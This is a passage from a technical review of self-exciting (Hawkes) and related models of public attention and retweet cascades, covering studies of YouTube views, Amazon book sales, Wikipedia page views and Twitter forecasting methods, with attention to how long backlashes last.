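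A harder test is to fit the model to one period and forecast another. This catches models that overfit the first period, and Koyama and Shinomoto's forecast of Reddit comments passed it. But a good forecast does not establish the cause. If public interest usually declines over a week, a model with a declining outside rate and no contagion may forecast the decline equally well, so that model needs to be tested on the same forecast. The test also requires setting data aside and assumes that the process works the same way in both periods. The month of coronavirus comments included several comparable weeks, but a product backlash may last only one week.

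## How long attention lasts after a shock

Most records of public attention are daily totals, such as views of a video, searches for a phrase or copies of a book sold, so researchers work from the shape of the rise and fall. As in the launch example, total activity fades more slowly than the influence of a single event (the direct memory), and the gap depends on the branching ratio, n. A company that hopes to sit out a backlash has to wait for the total to fade.

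### How cascades lengthen an exponential memory

With an exponential kernel the calculation takes a few lines. Suppose a botched launch lifts the intensity x posts an hour above its usual level. The influence of past posts fades at the rate β, which lowers x by βx an hour. Meanwhile the extra posts arrive at the rate x, and each raises the intensity by nβ, the height of the kernel at age zero, which adds nβx an hour on average. Therefore

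dx/dt = −βx + nβx = −β(1 − n)x, which gives x(t) = x(0) · e^(−β(1 − n)t).

The excess fades at the rate β(1 − n) instead of β, so the observed half-life is the direct half-life divided by 1 − n. If the direct half-life is 2 hours, activity halves every 4 hours when n is 0.5, every 10 hours when n is 0.8 and every 20 hours when n is 0.9. At n = 0.99 it takes more than eight days to halve. If angry posts draw responses for longer than other posts, β is smaller and all these times grow in proportion.

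An analyst who sees only the decline cannot recover both n and the direct half-life, because the curve reveals only the product β(1 − n). A half-life of 10 hours fits a direct half-life of 2 hours with n = 0.8, 5 hours with n = 0.5, or 10 hours with no contagion. The size of the response would separate these cases, since 100 outside posts lead to expected totals of 500, 200 and 100 respectively, but only if the analyst knows how many posts came from outside. Daily totals do not show this. With n = 0.8 and 100 outside posts arriving just after midnight, the expected extra posts on the first three days are 424, 61 and 12, and the first day's count does not distinguish the 100 outside posts from the 324 they triggered.

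Koyama and Shinomoto's fit to one week of coronavirus comments on Reddit gave a mean delay of 27 minutes between a comment and those it directly triggered, and a branching ratio n of 0.84. With an exponential kernel, activity after a shock would then fall to 37% of its starting level in 27/(1 − 0.84) minutes, or just under three hours. For the same fall to take two weeks with that mean delay, n would have to be 0.9987. If a controversy on such a forum lasts for weeks, it is more likely that fresh news keeps arriving or that some people respond much later than an exponential kernel allows.

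### When direct influence fades as a power of time

Late responses are the main reason to prefer a power-law kernel, whose density falls as 1/t^(1+θ) at long delays. The exponent θ is the earlier p minus 1, and the theory below takes it to lie between 0 and 1. Didier Sornette and Agnès Helmstetter worked out what such a kernel implies close to the critical point in *Endogeneous Versus Exogeneous Shocks in Systems with Memory*:

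- The direct influence of one event falls as 1/t^(1+θ).
- Total activity after a sudden outside shock falls as 1/t^(1−θ).
- Total activity around a peak that grew from within rises and falls as 1/|t|^(1−2θ), on average over many such peaks.

With θ = 0.4, the direct influence on day 10 is 4% of its day 1 level. Total activity on day 10 is 25% of its day 1 level after an outside shock and 63% after a peak that grew from within.

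Peaks that build from within last longest because they come from many small outside events whose cascades overlap by chance. By the time of the peak, many people have responded but have yet to set off responses of their own. The average path is symmetrical around the peak, and its height at a distance t is proportional to the integral of K(t + u) · K(u) over all u, where K is the response to a single outside shock. If the kernel is exponential, both K and this integral fall as e^(−β(1 − n)t), so attention recovers in the same way after a peak from within as after an outside shock. An analyst can therefore tell the two apart by their recovery only if the kernel has a long tail.

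Under the rule for outside shocks, a larger θ shortens the direct memory but slows the observed decline. *Generation-by-Generation Dissection of the Response Function in Long Memory Epidemic Processes* (Saichev and Sornette, 2009) explains this by counting generations: the direct responses to the shock, the responses to those, and so on. A chain of k responses usually takes a long time because one of its k waits was long, so its chance of ending near time t is about k times that of a single response, or k/t^(1+θ). The number of generations that have become active by time t grows as t^θ. Summing k/t^(1+θ) over those generations gives roughly t^(2θ)/t^(1+θ), or 1/t^(1−θ). A larger θ therefore brings in new generations fast enough to outweigh the shorter memory of each.

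If n is below 1, the slow decline eventually gives way to the fast one, 1/t^(1+θ), because late generations are too small to matter. Saichev and Sornette put the changeover at

t* = c · (n Γ(1 − θ)/(1 − n))^(1/θ),

where c is the kernel's early time scale and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For θ = 0.4 and c = 1 hour, this comes to about 3 hours at n = 0.5, 4 days at n = 0.8, 27 days at n = 0.9 and 30 years at n = 0.99. A slow phase of two months would therefore need n of about 0.93. If c is a day, though, 0.78 is enough, and daily data say little about c. Many authors take a long slow decline as a sign that a network is close to critical, but how close depends on a number that they can hardly measure.

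### Nearly five million YouTube videos

The best-known test of these rules is Crane and Sornette's *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function* (2008), which used the view counts of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos either had little activity or passed a statistical test for a plain Poisson process, and the other 10%, about 500,000, had bursts. Crane and Sornette sorted these into three groups by the share of views that fell on the busiest day and measured how fast views declined afterwards. The most common decay exponents in the three groups were 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2. These match the theory's values of 1 + θ, 1 − θ and 1 − 2θ if θ is 0.4, an estimate with an uncertainty of 0.1.

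If views fall as 1/t^p, they reach a tenth of their first-day level on day 10^(1/p):

| Share of views on the peak day | Exponent p | Crane and Sornette's reading | Views fall to half | Views fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 1.4 | Outside shock that hardly spread ("junk") | day 2 | day 5 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.6 | Outside shock that spread widely ("quality") | day 3 | day 46 |
| 20% or less | 0.2 | Growth by word of mouth ("viral") | day 32 | day 100,000 |

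The last figure, 274 years, only means that the formula cannot hold for that long. The times are also sensitive to θ. The middle group reaches a tenth on day 27 if θ is 0.3 instead of 0.4, and on day 100 if θ is 0.5.

The sorting rule guarantees part of this pattern, since a video that gets 80% of its views on one day must fade quickly. The fit of a single θ to all three exponents is better evidence because the rule does not guarantee it. Crane and Sornette also grouped the videos by exponent and looked at the days before the peak. As the theory predicts, daily views had grown markedly beforehand for videos with exponents near 0.2 and very little for the others.

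Figueiredo, Almeida and colleagues (2014), in *On the Dynamics of Social Media Popularity*, later looked for common shapes without assuming a power law. They clustered the view counts of 4,527 videos from YouTube's top lists and 19,562 found by random searches. In both sets they found three groups with a peak and a slow, medium or fast decline, much like Crane and Sornette's. They also found a fourth group, about a fifth of the videos, whose views kept growing. YouTube's own growth may explain some of that increase.

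Their evidence on how viewers arrived weakens the word-of-mouth explanation. YouTube's search and related-video lists brought in more viewers than any other route in the available records, which covered about a third of views or less. A video that YouTube keeps recommending can keep its audience for months even if no viewer tells anyone else about it.

Exponents from other data vary more. Sornette reports in *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* that downloads of his research papers jumped from less than one a day to several tens after a Danish newspaper printed an interview with their web address in April 1999. Downloads then fell with an exponent of 0.58, close to the 0.6 of the middle YouTube group. After a similar interview, the exponent was close to 1. Sornette suggests that the network was further from critical then, so the decline was partway between 1/t^(1−θ) and 1/t^(1+θ).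 This is possible, but it lets the theory fit any exponent between 0.6 and 1.4.

The same review includes one hostile reaction, the attacks on Arab people in California in the three months after 11 September 2001. The attacks fell with an exponent of 1.4, give or take 0.5. At that rate they would have reached a tenth of their first-day level between day 3 and day 13. The decline resembles that of the videos that hardly spread, but the estimate has a wide range and comes from one episode.

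### Books, records and the shape of the tail

Sornette, Deschâtres and colleagues (2004) had earlier applied the theory to books on Amazon in *Endogenous Versus Exogenous Shocks in Complex Networks*. Amazon keeps its sales secret but publishes sales ranks, which the website JungleScan recorded every six hours. For example, *Strong Women Stay Young* went from a rank in the 2,000s to sixth in less than 12 hours after the *New York Times* recommended it in June 2002. The novel *Heaven and Earth* peaked that same month without any such article, rising and falling almost symmetrically over about four months.

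Sornette and colleagues found about 1,000 sales peaks among some 14,000 books. They fitted a power law to the decline after each peak and kept the 138 peaks where the fit was good. The exponents formed two clusters, with medians of 0.75 and 0.45, and θ = 0.3 ± 0.1 accounts for both. Because both exponents are below 1, they concluded that n is very close to 1 and that most sales come from cascades of buyers rather than directly from news and advertising.

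Because the study kept only the declines that follow a power law, it cannot show that declines usually follow one, and Sornette and colleagues say that this was not their purpose. They left out about six peaks in seven, many of which had complicated paths, probably with several outside influences. A controversy with a launch, an apology and a lawsuit in the same month would look more like the excluded peaks. Sornette and Filimonov later showed that fitting a Hawkes model can give n near 1 even for data without contagion. The argument from exponents doesn't use such fits, but it too assumes that the outside influence ended when the peak did.

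Sales ranks are also an imperfect measure of sales. Deschâtres and Sornette (2005), in *The Dynamics of Book Sales*, converted ranks to sales with a rule based on one publisher's records. Under this rule, sales fall with the square root of the rank, so the book ranked 1,000th sells a tenth as many copies as the one ranked tenth. They limited their analysis to the top 10,000 books because they found that Amazon sometimes ranked slower-selling books by their whole sales history, which would make a decline look slower than it was.

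Lambiotte and Ausloos, in *Endo- vs. Exo-genous shocks and relaxation rates in book and music "sales"*, used the same website and reached a different view of the curve. They propose that sales decline exponentially to a new steady level:

S(t) = S∞ + (S₀ − S∞) · e^(−λt/2),

where S₀ is the level at the peak, S∞ is the new level and λ is the rate at which the rank worsens at first. Their clearest case is the singer Elliott Smith, who died in October 2003. Newspapers covered his death heavily for two days. One of his albums went from a rank of about 1,800 to 17 and settled at about 500 some weeks later. By the square-root rule, it was then selling almost twice as many copies as before. Three of his albums declined at the same rate once Lambiotte and Ausloos allowed for their different starting ranks.

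They then measured 111 shocks, 55 from outside and 56 that had built up gradually, over the 15 days after each peak. The average λ was 0.14 a day for outside shocks and 0.07 for gradual ones, which gives half-lives for sales of about 10 and 20 days. (The paper's abstract reverses the order, but outside shocks fade faster in both its data and its conclusion.) Both groups find that attention which built up slowly also fades slowly. They disagree on the shape of the decline, and the data hardly distinguish the two curves. For *Heaven and Earth*, over some 200 days, the typical error was 0.249 with the exponential curve and 0.278 with the power law.

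The two curves give similar answers for the first month. After an outside shock, the part of sales above the new level falls to a tenth in 33 days on the exponential curve, while sales on a power law with an exponent of 0.7 fall to a tenth in 27. After a year, only the new level remains on the exponential curve, while the power law still gives 1.6% of the first day's sales and keeps falling. A company would have a permanently larger number of critics under the exponential curve and a slowly shrinking number under the power law. A subcritical Hawkes process with fixed parameters always returns to its old average, μ/(1 − n), so a lasting new level would mean that the shock had changed μ or n.

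In a larger test using Wikipedia page views, Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, followed articles on earthquakes, aviation accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people for 300 days. Of the four formulas they compared, the sum of an exponential and a power law fitted best for earthquakes, aviation accidents and terrorist attacks. A power law plus a constant fitted slightly better for mass murders and the deaths of well-known people, but the differences were small in all five categories. In the combined formula, the exponential part has a half-life of about 1.7 days, and the power-law part takes over after 10 or 11 days. The power law's exponent is about 0.3, so views on day 11 take until about day 110 to halve.

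The simplest Hawkes account does not easily explain this order, because its power-law kernel makes the decline slow at first and steeper later. Igarashi and colleagues explain it with two kinds of reader, some with a passing interest who don't influence one another and others with a lasting interest who do. They did not observe individual readers, so this explanation is a guess. A Hawkes process could also produce the pattern if the news coverage itself lasted about a week. The steep part of the decline would then come from the coverage fading, and the slow part from the cascades it had set off.

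### Whether attention now fades faster

A shorter public attention span would shorten backlashes. In 2019 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reported that popularity had come to rise and fall more steeply around its peaks, in data that included Twitter, Google searches, books and films. They reproduced the change with a model in which topics compete for limited attention and people tire of each one. Rusu, Gros and Sándor (2026) extend that model in *Maximally chaotic competition for attention in the cultural domain* and find that faster feedback can also explain a shift over the past 40 years in the statistical distribution of how long albums stay on the music charts. According to *Social Physics* (2026), recommendation algorithms often shorten attention spans further by favouring short-term engagement.

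Okamura (2026), in *Logarithmic dispersion at marginal stability in collective attention*, took the 1,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles of each day from July 2015 to the end of 2020, just over two million records, and followed each for a year. Typical views fell roughly as a power of time, and the exponent rose from 0.216 for 2015 to 0.277 for 2020. At those rates, views dropped to half their first-day level by day 25 for the 2015 records and by day 12 for the 2020 records. The exponent did not rise every year, and Okamura says that six years are too few to establish a trend or its cause. The daily top 1,000 also includes articles that are always popular, so these times do not apply to a news story. The page-view data end in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

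Competition between topics may matter less than it does in the models. *Measuring the impact of hits* (2026) finds that when a new BBC article becomes very popular, attention to other BBC articles declines only about 2% faster than in comparable periods without a hit. If a company's critics behave like BBC readers, the company therefore cannot count on a bigger story to end the criticism.

### Reading causes from curves

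The onset of a burst is easier to interpret than its decline. A sudden jump with nothing before it points to an outside cause, and the book and video studies both use this sign. A gradual rise is less clear. Crane and Sornette's example of growth from within is searches for "Harry Potter movie", which rose before the film's release and fell almost symmetrically afterward. But studios announce release dates and advertise more as the date approaches, so a growing outside influence would produce the same curve. Sornette writes that one could argue no peak is purely endogenous, because some news is always reaching the network, and that a peak which grows from within also attracts media coverage, which adds an outside push.

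A slow decline is even weaker evidence of contagion. If newspapers gradually cover a subject less over several months, public interest can fall with the coverage even if no reader influences another. For example, a record of concern about nuclear power fading after the Fukushima accident could not by itself separate the effect of conversation from that of coverage. A slow tail also appears when people lose interest at different speeds. If half of an audience has a half-life of one day and the other half a half-life of 30 days, total interest first halves in under four days but later takes a month to halve. With a wide enough spread of speeds, the total can follow a power law exactly, although each person's interest fades exponentially. *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness* (2026) measures whether attention was spread out, concentrated near the end or renewed after a quiet spell,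 and deliberately makes no claim about the cause.

Large bursts don't require long cascades. In *Unraveling the Origin of Social Bursts in Collective Attention* (2019), Manlio De Domenico and Eduardo Altmann studied millions of Twitter messages about events such as the election of Pope Francis and the discovery of gravitational waves. Activity showed sharp spikes that lasted less than five minutes on average, and most came from retweets and replies. De Domenico and Altmann tested a simple model in which only an account's direct followers respond. If all accounts have similar numbers of followers, the model can't produce spikes as large as those observed. If a few accounts have enormous followings, it matches most spikes in retweets. Spikes in replies were larger still, and the model matched them only with the further assumption that people are more likely to respond to a well-connected account.

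In Hawkes terms, the number of direct responses varies so much from post to post that one message can produce a burst even if the average, n, is low. Nearly half of the replies in the #Keep4o protest went to Sam Altman or OpenAI, so a spike there may only mean that Altman had just posted. The study covers minutes, however, so it is little help in explaining why a controversy lasts for weeks.

### Adding the outside influence to the model

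Rizoiu, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Expecting to be HIP*, enter the outside influence as a measured input in a model of YouTube views that they call the Hawkes intensity process. It describes the average intensity, so daily totals are enough:

v(t) = a · s(t) + n ∫ g(τ) v(t − τ) dτ, with the integral running over delays τ from 0 to t.

v(t) is the expected rate of views, s(t) is the amount of outside promotion, a is the number of views that one unit of promotion brings directly, and g is a power-law density of delays. Each unit brings a/(1 − n) views in total when n is below 1. Rizoiu and colleagues measured promotion by daily shares or tweets, and allowed for unrecorded promotion with an initial shock and a constant input. Unlike Crane and Sornette's three classes, this model can follow a video through several rises and falls.

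"Expecting to be HIP" fitted a Hawkes model to the first 90 days of 13,738 YouTube videos and forecast the next 30. On a scale from 0 to 100 that ranked the videos by total views, the forecasts missed a video's place by 4.96 points on average, against 6.94 for a regression that also used past views and shares. For videos with a very large burst of sharing in the forecast period, the model's error was 5.11 and the regression's was 9.24. Both methods received the actual number of shares during those 30 days, so the test shows how well the model predicts views from known promotion, not whether anyone could have foreseen the promotion. The typical failure was a video with little or no recorded promotion, whose audience probably came from sources missing from the data.

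The fits to individual videos are less reassuring, with a θ of 5.37 for one music video and 0.41 for one news video. That spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single θ describes how people respond. For a video about a brain disorder, with only 36 shares in 90 days, the fitted response to one unit of promotion was about 8 × 10^74 views. The video did take off, as the fit implied it could, gaining 2.42 million views in the next 30 days. But the figure means the fitted cascade was supercritical, and a company could not use it to estimate how large a response would be.

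The model also doesn't establish whether shares cause views or views cause shares. Rizoiu and colleagues tested whether past shares help to predict views and whether past views help to predict shares, and found no consistent answer in either direction. One likely reason is that YouTube's share button is under the video, so many of the people who press it have just watched. Shares, which the model treats as outside input, are therefore partly a product of views.

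## What individually timed posts and shares show about fit and forecasting

Every retweet has a time stamp and a link to the tweet it repeats, so analysts can follow one cascade share by share, measure how quickly people react, and compare a forecast of the final count with the actual count two weeks later. Most of these studies use Twitter data from 2010 to 2019. Their forecasts come close for typical tweets, but models with quite different assumptions about how people influence one another often fit the same data.

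### Followers, reaction times and fading appeal

Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, adapted the Hawkes model to forecast how many retweets a tweet will eventually get. Their intensity for the retweets of a single tweet is

λ(t) = p(t) · Σ dᵢ · g(t − tᵢ),

where the sum runs over the original tweet and every retweet before time t. The mark dᵢ is the number of followers of the account that posted or retweeted at time tᵢ, so an account with 50,000 followers raises the intensity 500 times as much as one with 100. The infectiousness p(t) is the probability that a follower who sees the tweet retweets it, and g is the density of reaction times. The formula has no background rate because the original tweet starts everything. The branching ratio, n, is p(t) times the average number of followers.

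Not every follower is equally likely to respond, so a large account may have less effect than its follower count suggests. In *Modeling Information Cascades with Self-exciting Processes via Generalized Epidemic Models* (2020), Kong, Rizoiu and Xie raise the follower count to a power that they estimate from the data. If that power is 0.5, an account with 100 times as many followers has ten times the effect.

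Zhao and colleagues measured g directly. They chose 15 tweets from accounts with so many followers that nearly all the retweets must have come from direct followers, so the retweet times record reaction times. The density was flat for the first five minutes and then fell as 1/s^1.242, where s is the delay. By this formula, about a fifth of direct responses come within five minutes, half within 36 minutes, and a fifth after more than a day. The exponent corresponds to a θ of 0.24, lower than the 0.4 that Crane and Sornette inferred from the decline in YouTube views. Zhao and colleagues applied their estimate to all of Twitter, although it rests on 15 hand-picked tweets.

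The model lets p, a tweet's infectiousness, change with time because even very infectious tweets, which start with n above 1, eventually become less infectious. The drawback is that p(t) also reflects anything else that changes the rate of sharing. If a television report sends thousands of people to a critical tweet, p(t) rises as if the tweet itself had become more infectious.

### How SEISMIC makes a forecast

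The method, whose name stands for Self-Exciting Model of Information Cascades, needs only the retweet times and the follower counts:

1. Add up the followers of the author and of everyone who has retweeted so far.
2. Work out how many of them have had time to react. An account with 10,000 followers that retweeted 36 minutes ago counts for 5,000.
3. Divide the number of retweets by the result of step 2 to estimate p. SEISMIC uses only the second half of the tweet's life so far and gives the latest retweets the most weight, which leaves out the unstable start.
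4. Multiply p by the number of followers who have not yet had time to react. This gives the direct retweets still to come.
5. Divide by 1 − n to include the retweets that those will trigger, and add the retweets so far.

If n is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite and SEISMIC makes no forecast.

Suppose that a critical tweet has 100 retweets after an hour, that the accounts involved have 70,000 followers in all, and that 40,000 of them have had time to react. Ignoring the weights, p is 100/40,000, or 0.25%, and the remaining 30,000 followers should produce 75 more retweets. Later generations raise this to 79, for a total of 179. Zhao and colleagues then scale down the 79 because the tweet will keep losing its appeal. At one hour the factor is 0.562, which leaves 44 more retweets and a forecast of 144.

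They chose this factor to minimise the median error on a week of training tweets, so the forecasts' accuracy comes partly from that adjustment and not only from the theory of cascades. They also replaced the average follower count in step 5 with a fixed value of 20, partly because people's followers overlap, and found that the value made little difference. This suggests that the later generations hardly matter in most forecasts.

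Zhao and colleagues started with all 3.2 billion tweets and retweets posted between 7 October and 7 November 2011. They kept the 166,076 tweets from the first 15 days that got at least 50 retweets, trained the method on the first week and tested it on the next eight days. One hour after a tweet was posted, the median error in its predicted final retweet count was 15%. For a tweet that ends with 110 retweets, the median in the training data, that is 16 or 17 retweets. A quarter of the tweets had errors above 30%, and one in twenty above 62%. After ten minutes, the median error was 25%.

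SEISMIC was about 30% more accurate than its competitors, which included a regression that multiplies the count so far by a constant. Ten minutes after tweets were posted, its list of 500 likely hits included 78 of the 100 that people eventually retweeted most. But it made forecasts only once a tweet had 50 retweets, a level that most complaints never reach. It also could not forecast the most contagious tweets during their explosive phase. A tweet about Muammar Gaddafi's death that mentioned Justin Bieber stayed in that phase for 70 minutes. After an hour, 1.3% of all the tweets were still in it.

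The tweets date from 2011. Twitter, now called X, now shows people many posts from accounts they do not follow, so an account's follower count is a poorer measure of its audience than it was then. *Uncovering Non-Normality in Information Flow* (Wu, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) covers about 58,000 cascades on Japanese-language X between 2024 and 2026, each with at least 10,000 retweets, quotations and mentions. It sorts the hourly counts into seven typical shapes, four that begin with an abrupt rise and three that begin with a gradual one. After the peak, activity fades quickly in five of the shapes and falls as a power of time with an exponent below 1 in the other two. The paper uses "critical" for these two only as a label for slow decline.

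Wu and colleagues also tried to forecast how one-directional a cascade's network of shares would be. When they had observed less than 30% of the participants, between 51% and 72% of their forecasts came within 20% of the final value. That proportion passed 80% once they had observed 50% to 60% of the participants. These forecasts do not concern cascade size, so they cannot show whether SEISMIC's error would be larger on X today.

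### An audience that can run out

Retweets also slow down when most of the people likely to share a tweet have already done so. The finite-audience version of the Hawkes model in *SIR-Hawkes* allows for this, but its link to epidemic models covered only exponential kernels. Kong and colleagues extend the link to any kernel that declines steadily. A person who shares a post is "infectious" until they lose interest, at a moment that nobody records. If each active person prompts others at the rate β in a fresh audience, the kernel at age s is

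β · P(still active after time s).

With an exponential kernel, an interested person's chance of losing interest in the next hour stays the same over time, while with a power-law kernel it falls the longer they have stayed interested.

Kong and colleagues also correct the earlier proof that the two models have the same expected rate. If one person shares a post and the next share comes an hour later, the first person must still have been active then in the epidemic model, because nobody else could have passed the post on. The Hawkes formula leaves out this information, so its rate is never higher than the epidemic model's. In simulations, the resulting errors in the estimated parameters shrank as n grew.

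The models were fitted to the first 40% of each cascade in three collections: SEISMIC's tweets, 39,970 cascades of tweets with YouTube links, and 20,093 cascades of tweets with links to news sites. The rescaled times were then tested with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 1% level. The last row of the table shows a model in which people never lose interest.

| Share of cascades that pass | SEISMIC tweets | YouTube links | News links |
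|---|---|---|---|
| Power-law kernel, unlimited audience | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Power-law kernel, finite audience | 79% | 84% | 92% |
| Exponential kernel, unlimited audience | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Exponential kernel, finite audience | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| No loss of interest, finite audience | 73% | 87% | 89% |

The test is easy to pass. Even the model in the last row, which is plainly wrong about people, passes in at least 73% of cascades. The median cascade had between 41 and 111 tweets, so the first 40% typically contained only about 16 to 44, too few to reject many models. Kong and colleagues also measured how well each fitted model described the remaining 60%, and the power-law kernel did best. Assuming a finite audience improved the fit to these later tweets but lowered the power-law model's pass rates, so the evidence for a finite audience is mixed.

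Automated accounts may partly explain why the best-fitting kernel varies. Among the YouTube cascades where one model fit clearly better, it was usually the power law. But when more than 90% of the accounts were probably bots, the finite-audience exponential fit better about 60% of the time. Kong and colleagues counted every account that Twitter had suspended as a bot. Bots retweet one another in quick bursts, so an analyst who finds very short reaction times in a backlash should check who is posting before concluding that the public is unusually excitable.

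### Models without self-excitation

Lee and Wilkinson (2018), in *A hierarchical model of non-homogeneous Poisson processes for Twitter retweets*, leave out self-excitation entirely. In their model, the retweets of each original tweet form a Poisson process with the rate

h(t) = γ · t^(−a) · e^(−bt),

where t is the age of the original, and a and b set how fast the rate falls. The scale γ depends on the number of followers the author has. The model is hierarchical because it pools information from all the originals to estimate its parameters. Retweets do not affect one another, so a retweet that puts the post in front of 100,000 new people leaves the rate unchanged.

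One of the two collections covers 21 hours of tweets with the hashtag #thehandmaidstale after an episode of the TV series in June 2017. The most popular tweet got 204 retweets, whose times closely followed a power law with exponent a = 0.45 and no exponential cutoff. In Crane and Sornette's theory, an exponent below 1 is a sign of long cascades, but a declining rate without any contagion also describes these retweets well.

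The SEISMIC study has the best direct comparison. One competitor, a Poisson model whose rate falls as a power of time after the busiest moment, forecast poorly and could make no forecast for 5.8% of tweets after an hour. Unlike SEISMIC, it had no information about followers, but that probably does not explain the gap, because adding follower counts to the regression hardly improved the regression's forecasts. This is reasonable evidence that the self-exciting structure helps with forecasting, but it does not settle the question for Lee and Wilkinson's more flexible model, which uses the author's follower count.

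Their data also show that retweet forecasts can miss much of the activity around a topic. The #thehandmaidstale collection had 2,043 original tweets and only 971 retweets, and a collection about *Game of Thrones* had 25,420 originals and 29,751 retweets. SEISMIC treats each original as the start of a separate cascade and forecasts only its retweets, so a company that knew the final retweet count of every critical post still would not know how many new critical posts people will write.

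In a note updated since Twitter changed its name, Lee wonders whether the dynamics modeled in *Hierarchical NHPP for Twitter Retweets* (2018) still apply.

### Testing the family tree

The Hawkes model implies that children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren all have the same average number of direct responses, so it can also be checked one generation at a time. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues tested this in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (2020), using 7,736 retweet trees from Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 39,547 trees of tweets with web links from October 2010. They used the text and timing of each retweet to infer which earlier tweet had prompted it.

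The average number of direct responses was roughly constant from one generation to the next, at 0.46 for the referendum and 0.90 for the links. The distribution of responses per retweet also stayed much the same. The original tweets had more responses than later generations, partly because the data leave out tweets that nobody shared. The sample of links favoured large cascades, which probably raises the 0.90. In the referendum data, which are the closer parallel to a backlash, each retweet led on average to fewer than two retweets, including itself.

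Gleeson and colleagues then compared two explanations for the number of responses. In the first, every user who sees a tweet is equally likely to retweet it. In the second, users have limited attention, so their probability of retweeting is inversely proportional to the number of accounts they follow. Someone who follows 2,000 accounts is then a tenth as likely to retweet a given tweet as someone who follows 200. The second explanation fit the data better, so the follower counts that SEISMIC uses are only a rough measure of influence.

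This is good support for the family tree, but the reconstruction gives every retweet exactly one parent. If a user retweeted a post only after seeing three friends do so, the tree shows that user as the child of one friend and omits the influence of the other two.

### One exposure or several

A person may join in after a single exposure, as with a disease (simple contagion), or only after exposure from several acquaintances (complex contagion). Notarmuzi, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media*, looked for signs of both in about 900 million dated events from Twitter, Telegram, Weibo, Parler, Stack Overflow and the bookmarking site Delicious. Each time series contained all the uses of one hashtag or similar label. The Twitter data were a 10% sample of all tweets from October and November 2019, and the Stack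 Overflow data covered more than ten years.

(The paper's total of 207 million series is almost certainly a mistake. It includes 183 million series from Parler, exactly the number of Parler posts, although the Parler data contain only 23 million events. The supplement to the 2021 preprint by Notarmuzi and colleagues lists about 24 million series after cleaning, with 877 million events, 81% of them from Twitter.)

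They divided each series into "avalanches", runs of events with no gap longer than a set limit. They chose the limit separately for each platform, at the point where the largest avalanches varied most in size from one series to another. The limit was about 25 minutes on Twitter and more than eight hours on Telegram. On every platform, the number of avalanches of size S fell roughly as 1/S^τ, with τ close to 2.25. Physicists often take such power laws as evidence that a system is at or near a critical point.

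The value of τ matters because a critical branching process, like a Hawkes process at n = 1, gives 1.5. With τ = 1.5, about one in three avalanches that reach a given large size go on to become ten times larger. With τ = 2.25, only about one in 18 do. The higher value matches the random field Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. In its social version, person i joins when

H + hᵢ + (average state of the others) > 0.

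H is the strength of public information, which rises slowly, and hᵢ is the person's own inclination. Every other person counts as +1 after joining and −1 before. Each new participant therefore moves everyone else a little closer to joining, and a reluctant person joins only after many others have. The durations fit the theory less closely. Their exponent is about 2.5, whereas the theory gives 2 for the branching process and 3.5 for the Ising model. Notarmuzi and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of real systems, and their simulations of the Ising model with a billion agents deviate from the theory in a similar way.

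They also fitted both models to individual series that had at least 50 events and ten avalanches. At least one model adequately described the great majority of series, which split almost evenly between the two, with slightly more for the Ising model. Nearly 20% of the series were within 5% of the critical point, and these contained 53% of all events. The 30 most popular Twitter hashtags in the simple group were mostly about music, film and television, while those in the complex group were political, controversial or periodically recurring. This comparison is only an impression from two lists, but it suggests that the Hawkes model describes controversies less well than the Ising model does.

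The Hawkes formula adds each event's influence separately, so if one post raises the intensity by 0.5 an hour, five simultaneous posts raise it by 2.5. But suppose people join only after seeing two critical posts, and posts reach people at random. If people see 0.1 such posts on average, 9.5% of them see at least one and 0.5% see at least two. If the average doubles to 0.2, those shares rise to 18% and 1.8%, so the number who join nearly quadruples. The branching ratio n then depends on how many people are already posting. An estimate from a quiet month would understate the response to a launch, and 1/(1 − n) would no longer give the size of a cascade.

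Nonlinear Hawkes models can represent part of this. They pass the usual sum through a function Φ,

λ(t) = Φ(μ + Σ n · g(t − tᵢ)),

and if Φ rises faster than a straight line, posts reinforce one another. In the multiplicative model that Fujita and colleagues fitted to #bitcoin tweets, two posts that each raise the rate by half together raise it by 125% instead of 100%. But the intensity still does not depend on who wrote the posts, so one person who posts five times has the same effect as five people. Complex contagion requires different people. A model with a separate stream for each user could make that distinction. *Uncovering Social Network Activity Using Joint User and Topic Interaction* (2025) combines users and topics in a multivariate Hawkes model and reports a better fit than existing methods, on both simulated and real data.

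There are also reasons to doubt that the avalanches show complex contagion. Two unrelated tweets with the same hashtag belong to the same avalanche if they are 20 minutes apart. The Ising model also includes an outside influence, H, so a good fit could mean that people with different inclinations reacted to the same news rather than to each other. And the branching process used for comparison ignores the enormous differences between accounts. By a standard result, a critical branching process can have a τ of up to 2 if a few members trigger far more responses than the rest. If responses were proportional to followers, as in SEISMIC, the distribution of follower counts that Kong and colleagues use would give a τ of about 1.98. That is closer to the observed 2.25 than to 1.5, so a simple contagion with a few huge accounts could look much like a complex one.

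### Better forecasts without better explanations

Kong and colleagues improved on SEISMIC's forecasts by averaging two models, one with a power-law kernel and an unlimited audience, the other with an exponential kernel and a finite audience. They observed each cascade for an hour, then used a regression trained on other cascades to predict its final size from the fitted parameters. The average beat SEISMIC and every single model on all three collections. However, Kong and colleagues used cross-validation, which normally puts cascades from the same period in both the training and test sets and can make a forecast look better than it would be in use. SEISMIC's test tweets all came after its training tweets.

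*From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much random data splits can inflate the scores of neural networks that forecast cascades. Most earlier work had assigned cascades to training and test data at random, so a network could learn from later bursts and from users who appear in both sets. On a collection of physics citations, random assignment inflated the scores of CasFlow, a leading network, by 151% compared with a split by date. CasFlow also lost first place under the split by date to a simpler method that Peng and colleagues had built.

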